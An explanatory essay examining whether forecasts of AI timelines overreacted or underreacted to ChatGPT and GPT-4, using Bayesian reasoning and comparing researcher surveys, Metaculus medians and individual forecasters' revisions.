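# Did AI timeline forecasts overreact or underreact to ChatGPT?

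## What would count as overreacting to ChatGPT?

An AI timeline forecast gives the probability that machines will reach a defined level of capability by various dates. It might give a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2100. People usually quote the median, which is the year at the 50% mark. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, plan around such dates because a method that needs fifteen years of groundwork is of little use if the systems it is meant for arrive in five.

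Many of these forecasts shifted to dates years earlier around the time OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and the stronger model GPT-4 in March 2023. Forecasters may have overreacted to a machine that could hold a conversation, or they may have changed their forecasts too little. To judge this, we need a standard for how much the forecasts should have shifted.

### Why the milestone matters

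*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the largest survey from the period. In autumn 2023, the researchers asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues to forecast AI milestones. For each milestone, respondents gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Half were given probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90% and filled in the years. The other half were given horizons, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and filled in the probabilities. The researchers then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

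One milestone was high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents forecast when this would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. The median date in their averaged forecast was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. A separate group forecast "full automation of labor", when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median date was 2116.

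That gap of about 70 years is odd, since an occupation looks like a bundle of tasks. Grace and colleagues suspect that the wording affected the answers, though the second group had also just worked through specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have changed their expectations. The question format also mattered, since the median for HLMI was 17 years away among respondents who filled in years and 34 among those who filled in probabilities. Differences this large can hide any reaction to news, so before-and-after comparisons are only useful when the milestone and the question format stay the same. Forecasts of "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) call for the same caution because the term has several definitions.

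### What OpenAI released

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman described it as an "early demo of what's possible", according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*. OpenAI had adapted it from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training early that year (OpenAI, 2022). Human trainers wrote sample conversations and ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI trained the model further to favour the replies the trainers preferred. OpenAI warned in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes wrote plausible-sounding but incorrect answers.

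OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*, reported the same day that it had high exam scores but still had some of the faults of earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) placed GPT-4 in the top 10% of test-takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 in the bottom 10%. Scores rose from 70.0% to 86.4% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and from 48.1% to 67.0% on a set of short programming tasks. Progress was uneven, since both models stayed below the fifth percentile in competitive programming on the Codeforces site and got 2 out of 5 on the Advanced Placement exam in English literature.

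*A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) cites a reanalysis by Martinez that put GPT-4's bar exam result lower than first reported, at the 68th percentile among people who sat the exam in July and the 45th among qualified attorneys. The chatbot shock consists of the two releases and the attention and investment that followed them.

### How far a belief should move

Bayes' rule gives the correct size of a revision, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a hypothesis are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a 20% chance is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or 0.25. The rule, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) sets it out, amounts to one multiplication:

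odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false.

A forecaster overreacts to ChatGPT if she changes her belief more than the evidence warrants, and underreacts if she changes it less. Suppose that in early 2022 she gives "fast progress" in AI a probability of 20%, and that a system like ChatGPT is twice as likely to appear by the end of the year if progress is fast as it is otherwise. When the system appears, her odds should double from 0.25 to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. If she treats the evidence as six times as likely under fast progress, she ends at 60% and has overreacted. If she treats it as 1.2 times as likely, she ends at 23% and has underreacted.

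To turn "fast progress" into a timeline, suppose also that HLMI has a 70% chance of arriving by 2040 if progress is fast and a 10% chance otherwise. Her forecast for 2040 then changes as follows.

| Ratio applied | Odds of fast progress | Probability of fast progress | Chance of HLMI by 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before ChatGPT | 0.25 | 20% | 22% |
| 1.2 (underreaction) | 0.3 | 23% | 24% |
| 2 (correct) | 0.5 | 33% | 30% |
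| 6 (overreaction) | 1.5 | 60% | 46% |

How far a forecast should move depends on how much more likely the evidence was under fast progress than under slow progress, not on how impressive it looks. A chatbot that had a 60% chance of appearing under fast progress and a 30% chance under slow progress gives a ratio of 2, and so does one that had a 2% chance and a 1% chance. The second chatbot would be far more surprising, but it should shift a forecaster's odds by the same factor.

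The number of percentage points a forecast moved is also a poor guide to overreaction. With a likelihood ratio of 2, a person who starts at 5% should end just under 10%, while a person who starts at 50% should end at 67%. Two forecasters can therefore revise by very different amounts and both be right. The right revision also depends on what each forecaster already knew. An OpenAI employee who had used the underlying model for months had less to learn from its public release than a newspaper reader did.

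Misjudging the ratio is only one way to overreact. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reserves "overinference" for perceiving evidence as more informative than it is, and uses "overreaction" for the resulting behaviour. A forecaster can correctly read the ratio as 2 but neglect her prior, the 20% probability she held beforehand. If she reasons as if the odds had been even, she arrives at 67% and has overreacted without overinferring.

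In a laboratory experiment, Augenblick and colleagues showed participants a card from one of two decks, one with more spades and the other with more diamonds, and asked which deck it came from. The composition of the decks determines the correct likelihood ratio. For ChatGPT, anyone proposing a ratio has to argue for it from what people could reasonably have expected of language models in 2022 under each hypothesis, and most of the disagreement about overreaction is about that ratio.

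### Fit, coherence and accuracy

Critics may judge a forecast by any of three standards, often without saying which: whether the revision fitted the evidence available at the time, whether the forecaster's successive beliefs were consistent with one another, or whether the forecast proved accurate. Overreaction and underreaction, as defined above, are failures to meet the first standard.

Whether a forecaster's revision fit the evidence depends on what she could have known at the time. Someone who took GPT-4's top-10% bar exam score at face value in March 2023 relied on evidence that later turned out to be weaker than it looked, but her revision may still have fit what was public that week.

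A coherent forecaster's probabilities satisfy the martingale property, which means that her current probability equals the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she expects to be more confident next year on average, she already has reason to be more confident now.

She can still sometimes predict the direction of her next revision, though people often take this property to rule that out. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith shows why in an essay written soon after GPT-4 came out. If she is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to read the result in the newspaper, there is a 99% chance that her confidence will rise to 100% and a 1% chance that it will fall to zero. She can be almost certain that it will rise, yet the average of the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, is still 99%. The property does limit large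 moves. She should never give more than a 1-in-2 chance that her probability will double, or more than a 1-in-3 chance that it will triple, so if she is at 20%, she should give at most a 1-in-3 chance to ever reaching 60%.

In Carlsmith's example of a breach, someone estimating the risk of catastrophe from AI is 80% confident that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If he saw such a model he would put the risk at 50%, and otherwise at 10%, so his estimate today should be 42%. Suppose he says 18% instead, because the danger feels remote and he imagines that seeing the model would raise his estimate only to 20%. He will probably jump to 50% later, and he could have made most of that increase already. Timeline forecasters can make the same mistake. Someone who in October 2022 thought a fluent chatbot was likely within a year, and who would move his median date a decade earlier on seeing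 one, had reason to move it part of the way in October.

Coherence is an attractive standard because a critic can apply it without knowing the right answer. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives the example of a woman whose probability of a Republican victory moves from 35% to 54%, then 78%, then 44%. An outsider who knows nothing about elections can still ask whether someone whose beliefs move this much is learning anything, though statistical tests of this usually need many revisions. The constraint on belief movement applies to a probability, such as the chance of HLMI by 2040, but a median date need not obey it.

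The same person can overreact by one standard and not by another. Suppose Ruth and Tom both start with a 20% probability that AI progress is fast. Ruth thinks a system like ChatGPT has a 60% chance of appearing by the end of 2022 if progress is fast and a 30% chance if it is slow. Tom agrees about the 60% but puts the second figure at 10%. When ChatGPT appears, Ruth moves to 33% and Tom to 60%. If the evidence available at the time supported Ruth's 30%, Tom has overreacted. His forecasts are still coherent, because before the release he gave a 20% chance to seeing such a system and moving to 60%, and an 80% chance to not seeing one and falling to 10%, which averages to the 20% he started with. If progress then turns out to be fast, Tom's forecast was also closer to the truth than Ruth's.

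The psychologist Kenneth Hammond separated coherence from "correspondence", the agreement between a judgment and the facts. Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, traces how later writers stretched both terms, with correspondence coming to cover even speed and the saving of effort. If correspondence means only accuracy, more of one does not guarantee more of the other, but the two tend to occur in the same people. *How generalizable is good judgment?* compared superforecasters, who were chosen for their top accuracy in past tournaments, with less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. The superforecasters tied or did better on tests of coherence.

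Hindsight makes the standards hard to keep apart. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the thinking behind each from −3 to 3. In one case, a physician goes ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions. Across all pairs of cases that differed only in the outcome, they rated the successful version higher 44% of the time and the failed version higher 9% of the time. Anyone who grades 2023 forecasts by the AI of 2026 is susceptible to the same bias.

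A large revision in 2023 could overreact to ChatGPT and also correct a long underreaction to earlier evidence. Carlsmith writes that researchers had evidence of steady gains from larger models by 2020 at the latest, and that he expected rapid improvement in the abstract, yet part of him was still surprised when he tried the new systems. Suppose the evidence public before ChatGPT already justified 43% on fast progress, but a forecaster had stayed at 20%. If the release has a likelihood ratio of 2, the right belief afterward is 60%. A forecaster who jumps from 20% to 60% reaches the right belief, but moves three times as far as ChatGPT alone would justify from her starting point. Carlsmith's advice in such cases is to say "oops" and take the better number, even if it makes the forecaster's record less consistent.

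### Calibration needs more than one event

Calibration measures how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Of all the things a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% occur. Calibration applies to many forecasts taken together, and one outcome can't confirm or refute a single forecast between 0% and 100%. If progress turns out to be fast, that fits Tom's 60% somewhat better than Ruth's 33%, but it wouldn't greatly surprise either of them. Over twenty separate questions with the same probabilities, the difference would be clearer, because Ruth would expect about seven of the events to happen and Tom would expect twelve.

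Baron and Hershey make the same point with a deck of unknown composition, where a person can learn the proportion of red cards only from a series of similar draws. ChatGPT's release was one draw. The survey had 2,778 respondents, but they don't count as thousands of draws because they were all forecasting the same future and had lived through the same news. If AI advances faster than most of them expected, most of them will be wrong together. Grace and colleagues also asked about 39 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to building a payment site. These give more forecasts to check, and they can be checked sooner, but they aren't independent either, because a general speed-up in AI would bring many of the tasks forward at once.

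## How far did timeline forecasts move by the end of 2023?

Between summer 2022 and autumn 2023, AI researchers' median date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the median date for AGI moved about 26 years earlier between spring 2022 and spring 2023, but roughly two-thirds of that shift happened before ChatGPT's release. Some of the shift on Metaculus may also have come from new forecasters.

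### Surveys of AI researchers

In surveys by Grace and colleagues, the 50% date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The 2022 survey ran from 12 June to 3 August and had 738 respondents. The 2023 survey ran from 5 to 24 October, had 2,778 respondents and asked nearly the same questions. Between an earlier survey in 2016 and the 2022 survey, the date had moved by only one year, from 2061 to 2060, although OpenAI released GPT-2 and GPT-3 in that period.

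The change in who was surveyed probably explains little of the shift. In 2022 the researchers surveyed people who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal, but respondents from the new venues held similar opinions to those from the original two. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Among respondents who filled in years, the difference between the rounds had a p-value of 0.0001, meaning that a gap this large would almost never arise if opinion had stayed the same. Even the question format that produced the later date in 2023 gave 34 years, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

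Respondents revised their nearer forecasts far less. The 10% date for HLMI moved from 2029 to 2027. The median dates for the 32 narrower tasks included in both rounds came forward by 1.0 year on average, with 21 moving earlier and 11 later. Part of the difference is arithmetic, because a date only seven years away can't come forward by thirteen years.

The 50% date for full automation of labor moved much further, from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in the 2023 survey. But 28 of those 48 years only reversed an earlier move from 2136, the date in the 2016 survey, so the net change since 2016 is 20 years. A small rise in probability can also bring the median forward by decades, because the forecast probability increases so slowly over time. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reran the 2023 analysis and found that the pooled probability of full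 automation reaches 20% in 2051, 50% in 2110 and 80% only in 2843. The increase is slow because respondents are split, with one large cluster giving probabilities near zero for 2080 and 2100 and another giving probabilities near one.

In all three surveys, the forecast for full automation was more than sixty years later than the one for HLMI, and the gap was 104 years in 2022. Grace and colleagues offer several other possible reasons. They told only the HLMI group to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have pictured physical work when they thought of occupations but not when they thought of tasks. Or they may have estimated when employers would actually replace people, although the question's wording ruled that out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, makes the same mistake when it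 describes the full-automation estimate as requiring economic deployment.

The forecast a reader sees therefore depends a good deal on which question a writer quotes. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has received far more coverage than the full-automation date. He prefers to combine the two questions and take the median respondent instead of the average curve, which gives a 50% date of 2073 for 2023. He has very little confidence that using the median is an improvement, but his result shows how much the headline year depends on how the answers are analyzed. Respondents also disagreed widely. On the combined question, the middle half of them gave anything from a 1% to a 60% chance of automation by 2048.

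The two rounds had separate samples, so they can't show whether any individual changed their mind. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a rarer design, a 2019 survey of people who had also answered in 2016. Their pooled 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, a shift about as large as the one in the 2023 survey but towards later dates. The researchers who ran it still interpreted their results as evidence of stable opinion. So there is no sign that AI researchers were already drifting towards earlier dates before 2022.

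### The two Metaculus questions

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, and the site combines the answers into a running median. It has two long-standing questions on AGI. One is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), known as the "weak AGI" question, which opened in January 2020. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, interpret sentences whose meaning depends on common sense, match the 75th percentile of students on the SAT math section when given images of the exam, and learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

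The criteria for the other question, on AGI proper, are harder to meet. They include passing a two-hour Turing test with judges who are trying to unmask the machine, having expertise in many fields, and having enough robotic skill to do an assembly job from written instructions. 80,000 Hours points out in *Shrinking AGI timelines* that this definition is too strict in one way, because robotics lags behind other abilities, and too loose in another, because a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote work. Neither question is about HLMI.

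The weak AGI median moved both earlier and later between 2020 and 2023. It was about 2050 in early 2020, when only some 20 people had made forecasts, and fell to 2032 by August. It then rose over 2021, reaching 2047 in October. One user later guessed that forecasters had lost confidence because OpenAI hadn't announced GPT-4. By 12 April 2022 the median had dropped from 2042 to 2036, which Leong (2022) credited to several new research papers in *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*. (Leong wrote only "AGI", but the 2042 starting point matches the weak AGI question at that time and not the other one.) *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar) gives a median of 2028 on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT. By spring 2023 it was January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*.

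The median for AGI proper also fell early. It was mid-2057 in spring 2022, according to The Decoder. Hadshar gives 2040 for 31 October 2022, and the World Economic Forum's *Here's how experts see AI developing over the coming years* (2023) gives the same year for November 2022. By spring 2023 the median was October 2031. It probably changed little over the rest of the year, since *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) recorded it at 2032 in May 2024.

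In the comments on Leong's *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (2023), Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, read a plot of the AGI forecasts as showing the predicted date moving later throughout 2021 and then rapidly earlier. The reversal seemed to come around December 2021, which puzzled Gwern because the impressive new models of that period came out from February 2022 onwards. Another commenter thought the data too noisy to date the reversal to a particular month. Either way, the forecasts reversed well before ChatGPT came out.

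The user who made the plot fitted straight lines to it. Across all the forecasts, the predicted date moved 5.5 years earlier for every year that passed, and at that rate it would coincide with the current date in October 2025. Across the forecasts made since the start of 2022, it moved 16 years earlier per year and would coincide with the current date on October 31, 2023. The problem with such rates is that they depend heavily on the starting date chosen.

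### New forecasters or changed minds?

A Metaculus median can fall because people revise their forecasts or because newcomers with earlier dates join. In the comments on Leong's 2022 post, Basil Halperin raised the second possibility, noting that the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. Another commenter wondered whether the newcomers had thought carefully about the new papers or were following a panicked crowd.

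Newcomers alone could have moved the median forecast earlier, possibly by several years. Suppose each person gives a single date, none of the original 284 change theirs, and all 70 newcomers choose dates near the early end. The median of the enlarged group then falls at the original group's 38th percentile. The size of that shift in years depends on how spread out the original forecasts were, and they ranged over many decades.

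Metaculus gives more weight to recent forecasts when it calculates its median, so that the median responds when opinion changes. Someone who forecast in 2020 and never returned counts for less than someone who arrived last week. As a result, a burst of new forecasters can move the median faster than existing members change their minds. The weak AGI question went from about 20 forecasters to 747 by spring 2023. The new forecasters may also be atypical, since 80,000 Hours suspects that Metaculus draws people with an unusual interest in AI.

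Halperin considered both kinds of movement informative. A newcomer's forecast may be as good as anyone's, and in a market with real money it would make no difference whose view set the price. Judging overreaction, however, requires knowing whose forecasts moved the median, because a change in a group's membership may shift its median a lot even if no member has made a large revision. The published medians combine the two effects, so it helps to look at forecasters who answered more than once.

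### Forecasters who answered twice

Samotsvety is a small group of forecasters with a strong record, mostly on questions about geopolitics and technology that resolve within a year. In late 2022 the group gave a 32% chance of AGI within 20 years. On 21 January 2023, eight members, nearly the same people as before, forecast again. They defined AGI as a system that could pass an adversarial Turing test against a top-5% human with access to experts. Samotsvety (2023) reports an average probability of 31% by 2030 and 63% by 2050. The forecasters' median years ranged from 2034 to 2060 and averaged 2041. Epoch AI, a research group that reviewed timeline forecasts in early 2023, lists 2043 instead because Atkinson pooled the same eight forecasts differently.

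The group's estimated chance of AGI by about 2042 therefore rose from 32% to roughly 50%. The odds rose from 0.47 to about 1, a likelihood ratio of about 2. The estimated chance of AGI by 2100 rose less, from 73% to 81%, which multiplies the odds by 1.6.

The forecasters really had changed their minds, but only partly because of ChatGPT. They said they had spent more time on the arguments and now relied less on generic statistical rules for guessing when something unprecedented will happen, and neither of these reasons came from the reaction to ChatGPT. Their other reasons did. They had spent "significant time" with the latest systems, watched others build applications on them, and seen reports that Microsoft might invest billions more in OpenAI.

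The researcher Ajeya Cotra made her big revision before ChatGPT's release. Her influential 2020 forecast of transformative AI, meaning software with at least as profound an impact on the world as the Industrial Revolution, compared the computing power needed to train such a system with estimates for the human brain. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, published in August 2022, moved her median from about 2050 to about 2040. It also raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%, which she calculated was a likelihood ratio of about 3.

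She described the revision as a record of "fairly gradual changes" over two years, and much of it came from rethinking the problem. Her most important reason was that a system able to automate most AI research would be enough to transform the world, which is an easier target than the system she had imagined in 2020. She also corrected her estimate of how much computing a dollar bought in 2020, which had been almost ten times too low. She took into account that progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected, though she was unsure how much this should matter.

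Cotra suspected that she might still be revising her forecast too slowly, because a large revision makes a person's earlier view look unreasonable. She also saw pressure to revise too far, since most of her social circle already believed in short timelines and she had constantly heard that her dates were too late but rarely that they were too early.

In *Updating my AI timelines*, published in December 2022, Matthew Barnett, who had offered earlier that year to bet against people with short timelines, put his median for transformative AI at 2047. He defined it by world economic growth of more than 30% in a year or an event of similar significance. The first reason he listed was his experience with language models, including ChatGPT. Another was that almost everyone else seemed to be moving to earlier dates, which he thought deserved weight even after allowing for the bandwagon effect. When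 forecasters treat one another's revisions as evidence, a shift can spread well beyond the people who examined the original news, so several groups moving together is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### A tournament that closed just before ChatGPT

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 people, including 80 superforecasters, forecast catastrophic risks over four months in 2022. They stopped revising their forecasts on 31 October, so the results show opinion shortly before ChatGPT's release. Hadshar reports that the median date for "advanced AI" was 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among experts. To qualify, a system had to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn to play *Montezuma's Revenge*.

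That definition is harder to meet than Metaculus's weak AGI, which had a median of 2028 on the same day, and easier than its AGI, which had a median of 2040. The superforecasters' median was at least 20 years later than the Metaculus median, even for the harder Metaculus question. This difference between two groups of practised forecasters is larger than the shift on either Metaculus question after ChatGPT, so a before-and-after comparison that mixed the groups could not show how far forecasts had moved.

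The organisers surveyed participants again between November 2022 and February 2023, and the superforecasters who replied gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. This implies later dates than their earlier forecasts, but it isn't evidence that their views changed over the months when ChatGPT appeared. The new question used a much more demanding definition of AGI, in which cheap AI can fully substitute for human labor or transforms the economy to the same degree, and participants weren't rewarded for accuracy. The superforecasters' answers were also inconsistent, since about 26% put the chance of AGI by 2070 at one half or more, while about 38% agreed that it would arrive within 50 years.

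### How much of the shift came after the release

The main forecasts are below in order of date. A dash means that the source gives no sample size.

| Source | Milestone | Date of forecast | Sample | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Transformative AI (impact like the Industrial Revolution) | 2020 | 1 | about 2050 |
| Leong | Metaculus weak AGI (four tests) | August 2020 | — | 2032 |
| Leong | Metaculus weak AGI | October 2021 | — | 2047 |
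| The Decoder | Metaculus AGI (harder tests, plus robotics) | spring 2022 | — | mid-2057 |
| Leong | Metaculus weak AGI | 12 April 2022 | 354 | 2036 |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI (every task) | June–August 2022 | 738 in whole survey | 2060 |
| Grace and colleagues | Full automation (every occupation) | June–August 2022 | 738 in whole survey | 2164 |
| Cotra | Transformative AI | August 2022 | 1 | about 2040 |
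| Hadshar | Tournament "advanced AI", superforecasters | 31 October 2022 | 32–34 | 2060 |
| Hadshar | Tournament "advanced AI", experts | 31 October 2022 | 23–24 | 2046 |
| Hadshar | Metaculus weak AGI | 31 October 2022 | — | 2028 |
| Hadshar | Metaculus AGI | 31 October 2022 | — | 2040 |
| *OpenAI releases ChatGPT* | | *30 November 2022* | | |
| Samotsvety | AGI (adversarial Turing test) | 21 January 2023 | 8 | 2041 |
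| The Decoder | Metaculus weak AGI | spring 2023 | 747 | January 2026 |
| The Decoder | Metaculus AGI | spring 2023 | — | October 2031 |
| Grace and colleagues | HLMI | October 2023 | 1,714 | 2047 |
| Grace and colleagues | Full automation | October 2023 | 774 | 2116 |

The Metaculus medians from 31 October 2022 show how much each forecast moved before and after ChatGPT's release. The AGI date came forward by about 17 years between spring 2022 and 31 October, and by another 8 or 9 years over the following months, which included the releases of both ChatGPT and GPT-4. The weak AGI date, which had been October 2042 at one point in spring 2022, came forward by 14 or 15 years before ChatGPT's release and by 2 or 3 years after it.

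The forecast wait for AGI fell by about half both before and after ChatGPT's release, from about 35 years in spring 2022 to about 17 in October and between 8 and 9 the next spring. Newcomers may have caused part of either drop. The wait for weak AGI fell from about 20 years to between 5 and 6, and then to under 3. The later fall looks small in calendar years because a date that is already close has little room to move.

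AI researchers seem to have changed their forecasts later than Metaculus forecasters did. When Grace and colleagues ran their 2022 survey, that spring's new models were public and the Metaculus medians had already dropped, yet the researchers' 50% date for HLMI was still within a year of its 2016 value. The cause of its move to 2047 probably came between August 2022 and October 2023. Those months also brought rival chatbots, two widely publicised letters about the dangers of AI, and the first government moves towards regulation, but most of these resulted from the attention that ChatGPT and GPT-4 attracted. The chatbot shock can therefore account for most of the 13-year fall in the researchers' date, about a third of the 26-year fall in the Metaculus AGI date, and none of the ten-year fall in Cotra's date.

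## How much new evidence did ChatGPT carry?

Evidence only about three times as likely under fast progress as under slow progress could produce a shift as large as the 13 years in the researchers' surveys. Whether ChatGPT and what followed were evidence that strong depends on what a forecaster already knew. Most forecasters had not read the main papers on language models from 2020 to 2022. Those who had could learn little from ChatGPT itself, and somewhat more from GPT-4 and the investment that followed.

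### What was public by autumn 2022

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next word of a text. Loss fell smoothly as model size, training text and computing power grew. Doubling the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, cut the loss by about 5%. The trend held over more than six orders of magnitude with no sign of flattening, and the researchers expected larger models to do better. But a reader couldn't tell from the trend in loss when a model would write a passable essay.

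Within months, OpenAI tried a much larger model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reported that GPT-3 could attempt a new task after seeing a few examples in its input, with no further training. The model did three-digit arithmetic and wrote short news articles that people struggled to tell from human-written ones, but it did poorly on some tests of inference and reading comprehension.

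In 2022, AI progressed faster than forecasters had expected. The machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest in 2021 in which 73 competitive forecasters predicted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which GPT-3 had scored 43.9%. They expected the best model to reach 57.1% by June 2022 and 63.4% by June 2023. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported that DeepMind's Chinchilla scored 67.6% in March 2022, beating the 2023 forecast fifteen months early. DeepMind achieved this with a quarter of its previous model's parameters and the same amount of computing by training Chinchilla on more text.

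The forecasters missed by more on MATH, a set of problems from high-school competitions. They had expected a score of about 13% by June 2022 and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, according to a 2023 review of the contest by Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper on the blog Planned Obsolescence. Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM scored 8.8% in 2022. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) created Minerva by training PaLM further on scientific papers and mathematical web pages. Minerva scored 33.6% with one attempt per problem and 50.3% when the researchers took its most common answer from 64 attempts. The best published score before Minerva was 6.9%.

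Not all of this evidence clearly favoured earlier dates. Chinchilla showed that large models need more training text than researchers had assumed. In the comments on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, one reader worried that the text would run out, because an outside estimate put the public supply at 3.2 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) and Cotra's median estimate for a transformative model was 22 trillion data points. Another reader concluded nearly the opposite, that a model much smaller than the human brain might reach human-level performance with enough data.

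### What ChatGPT and GPT-4 added

ChatGPT added little capability. OpenAI trained it with the same methods as an earlier model, InstructGPT, apart from slight differences in how it collected the data. The company had announced another GPT-3.5 model two days before the release, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT and GPT-3.5 series as GPT-4 rumors fly* (2022). Heaven's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* reports that OpenAI's staff regarded ChatGPT as a more polished version of a two-year-old technology. On MMLU, OpenAI measured GPT-3.5 at 70.0%, while the best outside model scored 70.7%. On school mathematics problems, the scores were 57.1% and 58.8%. GPT-3.5 had a clear lead only in programming, where it scored 48.1% against PaLM's 26.2%.

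GPT-4 was a bigger step. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, 11 points above the best earlier system, including systems tuned for the test. On the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, it reached the 88th percentile, compared with the 40th for GPT-3.5. But a reanalysis cited in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* put GPT-4 at only the 15th percentile among qualified attorneys on the written parts of the bar exam.

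OpenAI had foreseen part of this step. It predicted GPT-4's final loss accurately from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power, and GPT-4's success rate on most of a set of programming problems from models with at most a thousandth. Outsiders couldn't run those experiments, but they could learn from the surprises of 2022, as Steinhardt did. In mid-2022 he published new forecasts for July 2023. The MMLU result fell at the 66th percentile of his forecast and the MATH result at the 41st, so progress on both tests was close to what he expected.

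ChatGPT's larger contribution was ease of use. It was free, and people could ask it follow-up questions in ordinary language. According to Thompson's *GPT-3.5 + ChatGPT* (2022), ChatGPT gained a million users in five days and 100 million in two months, while GPT-3 took up to two years to reach a million. Neither the interface nor the number of users is much evidence of how soon machines could do every job. But the strong demand suggested that companies could earn money from language models, and that investors would therefore pay for larger ones.

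### The argument for a small revision

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that people should rarely change their beliefs much because of one striking event. He imagines someone who thinks two theories are equally likely. Under one, the chance that a laboratory leak causes a pandemic is 33% per decade, and under the other it is 10%. If such a pandemic then happens, her confidence in the first theory should rise from 50% to 76%, but her estimate of the chance for the next decade should rise only from about 21% to 27.5%. If she didn't want strict controls on dangerous research at 21%, she probably shouldn't want them at 27.5%.

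Alexander recommends estimating in advance how often such events will happen. Before the 11 September 2001 attacks, an analyst could have studied past terrorism and estimated that an enormous attack would happen about once every fifty years. When one happened, she could have checked her estimate and kept the policy she already thought right.

That essay doesn't mention AI, but Alexander applies its argument to AI in Astral Codex Ten's *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*. He advises people to start with a curve of AI growing more powerful over time, so that individual warnings don't change their forecasts much. He is criticizing the opposite mistake, which is to conclude that later models will be harmless because several earlier ones were.

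By October 2022, someone following AI closely knew that GPT-3 could write fluently, that newer models were much better, and that OpenAI was training models to follow instructions. She might have given a chatbot of ChatGPT's quality a 90% chance of appearing within a year if progress was fast and an 80% chance if it was slow. Those figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so ChatGPT's release should hardly have moved her forecast.

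### Replies to the argument

Alexander allows for large revisions when an event reveals a flaw in someone's model of the world, or when that person had thought the event nearly impossible. Many experts were in that position. Planned Obsolescence notes that in 2021 Steinhardt expected even less progress on MATH than the contest's forecasters did, and he believed most of his colleagues expected slower progress than he did. The researchers in the mid-2022 survey thought AI was years away from writing a high-school history essay or answering easily googled questions better than an expert. ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told a US Senate committee in 2023 that the "giant leap" had surprised him and many others.

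ChatGPT's release drew some people's attention to about three years of results they had missed or discounted. For them, a large revision to their timelines in 2023 could make up for an earlier underreaction.

People outside the field had another reason to wait. A commenter on Leong's 2023 post pointed out that AI news had long shared the breathless tone of cryptocurrency scams. Most readers couldn't tell a system that worked, such as GPT-4, from one that had disappointed, such as IBM's Watson, until they could try it. On this view, the evidence reached the public only when OpenAI gave them access.

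The other main reply is that Alexander's calculation treats the event as one draw from a process that stays the same afterwards, but ChatGPT changed the process by attracting investment. In the formula Kaplan and colleagues fitted, ten times as much computing power lowers a model's loss by about 11% if the developer uses it well. Computing power costs money, so a product that attracts billions of dollars can make later systems arrive sooner even if it contains no technical advance.

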